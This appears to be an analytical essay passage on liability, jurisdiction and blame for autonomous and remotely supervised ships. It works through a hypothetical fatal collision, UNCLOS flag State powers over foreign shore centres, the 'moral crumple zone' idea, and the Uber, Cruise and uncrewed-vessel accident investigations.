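Japan's MEGURI2040 programme, which the Nippon Foundation supports, has gone further, with four vessels and two shore centres. The authorities have evidently accepted one of the vessels, the Genbu, for commercial service, but with crew aboard. Its record can show how well the navigation system performs and how often the crew has to correct it. It can't show how operators ashore would manage without a crew aboard.

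The conditionally empty bridge planned for an ore carrier owned by the South Korean company Polaris Shipping is at a much earlier stage. The classification society ABS and its partners announced a design study in 2026, which is not an approval to sail that way. The officers' supervision would be passive in RBAT's terms while they were away from the controls, so the designers would have to show that the sensors can detect small boats without human help.

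## Who answers when supervision fails?

A certificate allows an uncrewed ship to sail but does not determine who pays or who goes to court if the ship kills someone. The law firm Hill Dickinson's guide to the MASS Code, *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026), notes that the Code does not address liability. The answers have to come from older rules, most of them written for crewed ships.

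### One collision, six parties

Suppose a cargo ship of 1,500 gross tonnage sails through British territorial waters with nobody aboard. It flies the Liberian flag, and a shore centre in Norway supervises it. The navigation system wrongly classifies a small wooden fishing boat as an echo from the waves and gives no alert. The remote operator, who is also watching two other ships, misses the boat on the radar display. The master, who also commands one of those two ships, has spent the past six minutes dealing with an engine alert on it. The cargo ship hits the boat, and one of the two people in the boat dies.

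The dead man's family will want compensation, and the police will want to know whether anyone committed a crime. Compensation and criminal liability follow different rules, and neither set of rules places responsibility on a single party.

| Who | Possible failing | Rule under which they might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Overlooked the boat | British collision regulations; negligence |
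| Master | Left the ship without a proper lookout while busy with another | British collision regulations; action against the master's certificate |
| Shipowner | Chose a poor arrangement, or answers for other people's mistakes | British collision regulations; collision law, for compensation |
| Shore centre company | Gave one operator three ships to watch | Negligence; its contract with the shipowner |
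| Software maker | Supplied a system that missed wooden boats | Product liability; its contract with the buyer |
| Flag State | Approved the arrangement on weak evidence | Article 94 of UNCLOS, a duty to other States |

Under British regulations of 1996, if a ship breaks COLREG in British waters, the owner, the master and anyone else responsible for the vessel's conduct at the time can be prosecuted. Each has a defence if they took all reasonable precautions. A master who had asked for a second operator before entering the fishing grounds would have a much stronger defence than one who had accepted three ships per screen. A manslaughter charge would require gross negligence, which is far harder to prove.

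Compensation also depends on fault. Under the Collision Convention of 1910, which underlies the law of many maritime countries, each ship is liable in proportion to its fault, and there is no legal presumption of fault. If the operator overlooked a visible echo, the family has a good case, since employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence. The owner may argue that the operator works for the shore centre, but the family can also sue the centre.

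The case is much weaker if the boat never appeared on the operator's screen and the owner had tested the software properly. Under the convention, a collision without fault is an accident, and the victims bear their own losses. If the ship had spilled fuel oil instead, the owner would have had to pay without proof of fault under a separate convention on pollution from ships' fuel. Friedman wonders whether a spill that technology causes by itself would count as pollution under UNCLOS, which defines pollution as something people introduce into the sea, directly or indirectly. It probably would, because people chose to send the ship and so introduced the oil indirectly.

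Even a family that proves fault may not recover its full loss. Britain, like many other countries, lets shipowners limit their liability according to the size of the ship. For this ship, the limit is 3.02 million special drawing rights (a unit based on several currencies), or about $4 million, for all deaths and injuries combined. The owner loses this protection only by causing the loss intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably result.

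A software maker would probably not qualify for that limit, which makes it an attractive party to sue. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it does not cover damage to a working boat, and lawyers disagree about whether software alone is a product. A new EU directive counts software as a product, but only applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The maker could also cite its manual in its defence if the manual told the operator to watch for small wooden boats.

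The family could not use article 94 against Liberia, because flag States owe that duty to other States.

### A ship, a shore centre and an accident in three countries

Britain can prosecute over a death in its own waters, but if the ship was operated from Norway, British police would have to ask the Norwegian authorities for help to seize logs or question the operator.

Under article 97 of UNCLOS, only the flag State or a person's own country may prosecute a master, or anyone else "in the service of the ship", over a collision on the high seas. The drafters had no reason to consider whether this covers people on land. If it does, and a Filipino living in Norway were master of a Liberian ship, Liberia and the Philippines could prosecute him but Norway could not, even though the control room is in Norway and only Norwegian police could enter it.

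Liberia has a duty to control the ship, which it can hardly do without some control over the people supervising it. Halog and Margat (2025), in *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres*, argue that UNCLOS gives a flag State no such power on another State's land. The part of the convention that contains article 94 applies to the sea. A shore centre is not a ship, and in their view people who never serve on a ship are not its crew, though they acknowledge most scholars take a broader view.

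A 1999 judgment about the tanker Saiga gives that broader view some support. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated the ship and "every person involved or interested in its operations" as a unit linked to the flag State. Those words easily cover a remote operator. Halog and Margat reply that the tribunal meant people and cargo physically on board. They are probably right, but if that leaves remote operators outside the flag State's jurisdiction, no State has a duty under article 94 to oversee them, because Norway is not the flag State.

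Their other argument, which does not depend on the meaning of "ship" or "crew", rests on the distinction in international law between making rules and enforcing them. Liberia may be able to make rules for a centre in Norway, but it has been clear since the *Lotus* judgment of 1927 that a State may not use its power on another's territory without permission. Liberian inspectors therefore need Norway's consent to enter the building. When the Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers, surveyed 12 States about this in 2025, some saw no obstacle to a centre abroad, while others expected trouble with enforcement or conflicting laws.

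Scholars and governments have discussed several arrangements:

- **A bilateral agreement.** Norway would let Liberia inspect the centre and enforce its rules there. Norway could still withdraw its consent, perhaps in the middle of a dispute about an accident.
- **Delegation.** Norway would supervise the centre on Liberia's behalf. Halog and Margat object that Liberia's connection with the ship would then become a legal fiction, whereas UNCLOS requires a "genuine link".
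- **Outside certification.** Another government or an approved organisation would audit the centre, as already happens with shipping companies' safety management. IMO's Legal Committee has given this idea general support. But the people in a company's office do not normally steer the ship, so an audit there leaves less to chance.
- **Shared jurisdiction.** States would divide the supervision between them by function. Halog and Margat favour this, but it would mean rewriting part of the law of the sea, and UNCLOS took nine years to negotiate.

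Halog and Margat conclude that, under present law, a flag State may not register an autonomous ship whose shore centre is in another country. That seems too strict for everyday safety. A flag State such as Liberia could make access to the centre a condition of the ship's certificate and withdraw it if anyone refused entry, and ports could then detain the ship. Halog and Margat consider this and reply that the flag State would still be relying on other States, as flag States already do when they ask foreign ports to detain ordinary ships.

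Their objection is much stronger after an accident. Withdrawing a certificate does not produce the logs or make an operator answer questions. The Code requires logs to be stored for at least 30 days, but a request for evidence from one country to another can easily take longer. An agreement to preserve and share the records might therefore help investigators more than a right of inspection.

### Slow work in the Legal Committee

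IMO's Legal Committee, which deals with the liability conventions, decided in 2021 that autonomous ships could fit within them without major changes. It has not proposed new liability rules for these ships since. *IMO LEG112 2025* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, reports that delegates at the committee's March 2025 session examined jurisdiction over remote operations centres, among other legal questions. The committee also changed its timetable for autonomous ships to match the safety committee's, according to IMO's *Legal Committee, 112th session (LEG 112)* (2025).

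In April 2026 the committee revised that timetable again but rejected a proposal to set up a working group at its next session. The *LEG 113 meeting summary* (2026) from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, says the committee thought this premature until the safety committee had made progress on the MASS Code. The safety committee adopted the Code a month later, so that reason no longer applies. At the April session, the legal committee also agreed there was a clear gap in liability for ships that use fuels such as ammonia, and asked a group to work on the problem before the next meeting. It has not identified a similar gap for autonomous ships, although the fishing-boat case suggests one.

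The committee has done more for seafarers detained by foreign police. In 2025 it adopted guidelines on due process, protection from coercion, and wages and medical care during the proceedings. But governments have not settled whether a remote operator is a seafarer, so the guidelines might not apply if British police arrested a remote operator who was on holiday in London.

### The moral crumple zone

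In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the person nearest the controls, even if that person had little control over what happened. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish drew on a few well-known accidents, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France flight 447, which can show how this happens but not how often.

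The remote operator in the fishing-boat case is in this position. The operator was the last person who could have prevented the collision, is easy to identify and appears in the logs, whereas the decision to have one person supervise three ships may have come out of a dozen meetings.

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its 2019 accident report that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 110 metres away, but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. With 1.2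 seconds left, it detected that a crash was imminent. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second, to avoid braking for false alarms, so the warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. These choices left one person as the only protection against a crash. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company in 2019, but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation, the only criminal penalty in the case.

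But the other half of Elish's claim, that the person had little control, fits less well. The NTSB found that a mobile phone had distracted Vasquez throughout the trip, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her inattention as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to deal with their growing complacency as contributing causes. Uber filmed its operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Vasquez had a real chance to prevent the death, but her job made it likely that she would miss it. Elish's claim therefore holds for how the criminal law distributed punishment in Arizona, but it was not wrong to blame Vasquez. Uber did face civil consequences, settling with members of Herzberg's family within days.

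On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi with nobody at the controls. The taxi struck her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and believed that Cruise had misrepresented their safety.

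The financial penalties were for how Cruise reported the crash. Its first reports to the road safety regulator, NHTSA, did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million. Later that year it admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and it paid a criminal fine of $500,000.

This counts against the claim that an individual operator always gets the blame. The taxi had no driver, and regulators pursued the company. Neither federal penalty was for the dragging itself. It is much easier to prove that a report omitted a fact than that an engineer was criminally careless in deciding how a car should behave after a collision. If Cruise had reported everything promptly, it might have lost its permits but paid neither penalty. The two cases differ in too many ways to show that removing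 the operator moves the blame to the company, though we would expect that if Elish is right.

### What investigators have found on the water

Official investigations of uncrewed vessels have so far dealt with much smaller craft than cargo ships. On 10 August 2024 a 45-foot pleasure boat ran over an uncrewed research vessel belonging to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) on Lake Erie, several miles off Monroe, Michigan. The research vessel was less than five metres long, with about a foot of its hull above the water. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026) reports that the boat was travelling at about 20 knots and that the impact threw its operator to the deck, causing minor injuries.

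The research vessel was holding its position automatically, returning to preset points whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away, but it could not assess the traffic or avoid a collision by itself (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*). A remote pilot was monitoring it from home, and its navigation cameras were off. The NTSB found this monitoring passive and insufficient for waters that pleasure boats often use, and concluded that the vessel in effect had no proper lookout.

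A more attentive pilot would hardly have helped, because the pleasure boat was not transmitting its position and, with the cameras off, the pilot had almost no way to see it coming. Blaming the pilot for failing to react would have been the mistake that Elish describes. The NTSB instead addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations (listed in Swanson, 2026, *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*). It asked NOAA to match remote monitoring to each vessel's actual autonomy, mode and location, and to make sure other boaters can see its vessels. It asked the manufacturer to make this model more visible, and the Coast Guard to write national standards. The Coast Guard had been drafting guidance on uncrewed vessels since 2020 but had not published it.

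Accident investigators try to prevent future accidents, so the recipients of their recommendations are a poor guide to whom a court would blame. In Britain, a report by the Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) is inadmissible in court proceedings about liability unless the court or the chief inspector decides otherwise.

In a similar collision on 19 September 2025, the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend and the uncrewed survey vessel X18 collided in a wind farm 25 nautical miles east of Felixstowe. The X18 sank, but nobody was hurt. MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) gives only the facts and makes no finding about supervision. The investigators have examined visibility and communication between the two vessels and the rules for uncrewed vessels, and are drafting the full report. CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew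 transfer vessel*, which appears to describe the same accident, reports that the larger vessel was heading into the sun's glare and its crew did not see the low craft. CHIRP is a British programme that collects confidential safety reports from seafarers, so its accounts do not have the weight of an official investigation.

In both collisions, the crewed boat ran into a small vessel that was hard to see. An uncrewed cargo ship would be the larger and more dangerous vessel, and its supervisor would have to spot the small boat, but neither case shows whether a supervisor could do so.

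### A company that answers, or a master who can refuse

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to protect the user of a self-driving car from blame for the system's failures. Once the relevant sections are in force, a user-in-charge will not commit an offence because of the way an authorised car drives itself. The company responsible for the authorised car answers to the regulator, which can fine it, order it to put things right or withdraw the authorisation. Users remain responsible for matters such as insurance and the car's condition, and for the driving once the time allowed for a requested takeover has run out. The Act also makes it an offence for a company to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold safety information, which was the central issue in the Cruise case.

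Under an earlier British law, passed in 2018, the insurer pays the victim of a crash caused by a self-driving car before blame is settled, then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The fisherman's family has no similar right to payment when a self-steering ship causes the accident.

Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that maritime law keeps responsibility with the master, even when the master is ashore. In the case of the fishing boat, this rule seems likely to make the master a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure they had little control over, because the master was dealing with a real problem on another ship and received no alert about the boat.

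The best defence of the maritime rule is that it gives one answerable person both a reason to refuse unsafe operations and the authority to do so. A master who may face prosecution after an accident will think hard before sailing into a storm with a faulty radar. Under SOLAS, neither the owner nor the company managing the ship may prevent the master from taking a decision that is necessary for safety in the master's professional judgement. The user of a self-driving car has no comparable power over its maker and usually lacks the training to judge what the software can do.

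SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report* describes what can happen when authority is missing or unclear. The team responsible for an uncrewed survey vessel was worried about worsening weather, but commercial pressure kept the mission going beyond the vessel's planned limits. The vessel capsized in busy waters on its way back to port. CHIRP called for clear lines of responsibility, including who has the final say over sending out and recovering such vessels. It also asked whether the owners had accepted more risk because nobody was aboard. A master ashore does not share the physical danger that a master aboard would face, so legal responsibility has to prompt some of the caution that fear would prompt at sea.

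People who are not at the controls can also be held responsible. A Norwegian court convicted the master of the NCL Salten, who was off watch when the ship ran aground, because he had taken away the key to the alarm. He had full control over that decision, so defenders of the rule would approve of the result.

The threat of prosecution works less well against defects that the master cannot know about. It gives a master no reason to refuse a voyage if nobody has disclosed that the latest software update fails to detect wooden boats. A master who did find out could only keep one ship in port, while the maker could correct the whole fleet. The power to refuse may also be weaker in practice than in law, because a master who works eight-hour shifts for a contractor and can be replaced at the next handover risks losing the job by saying no. According to CHIRP, British operators of uncrewed vessels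 must formally nominate both a master and a remote operator, and the remote operator may control only one vessel at a time. That limit protects the operator from impossible duties and also protects other boats.

The British and maritime approaches are compatible. A flag State could keep masters answerable for decisions they make themselves, such as whether to sail, how many ships to command and whether to act on a warning, but protect them from prosecution over an error that no display revealed. It could also require owners' insurers to compensate victims first and argue about fault afterwards. Under these rules, the master in the fishing-boat case would have to justify commanding two ships in waters full of small craft, and the owner and the software maker would have to explain why the system misclassified one of those craft as a wave.
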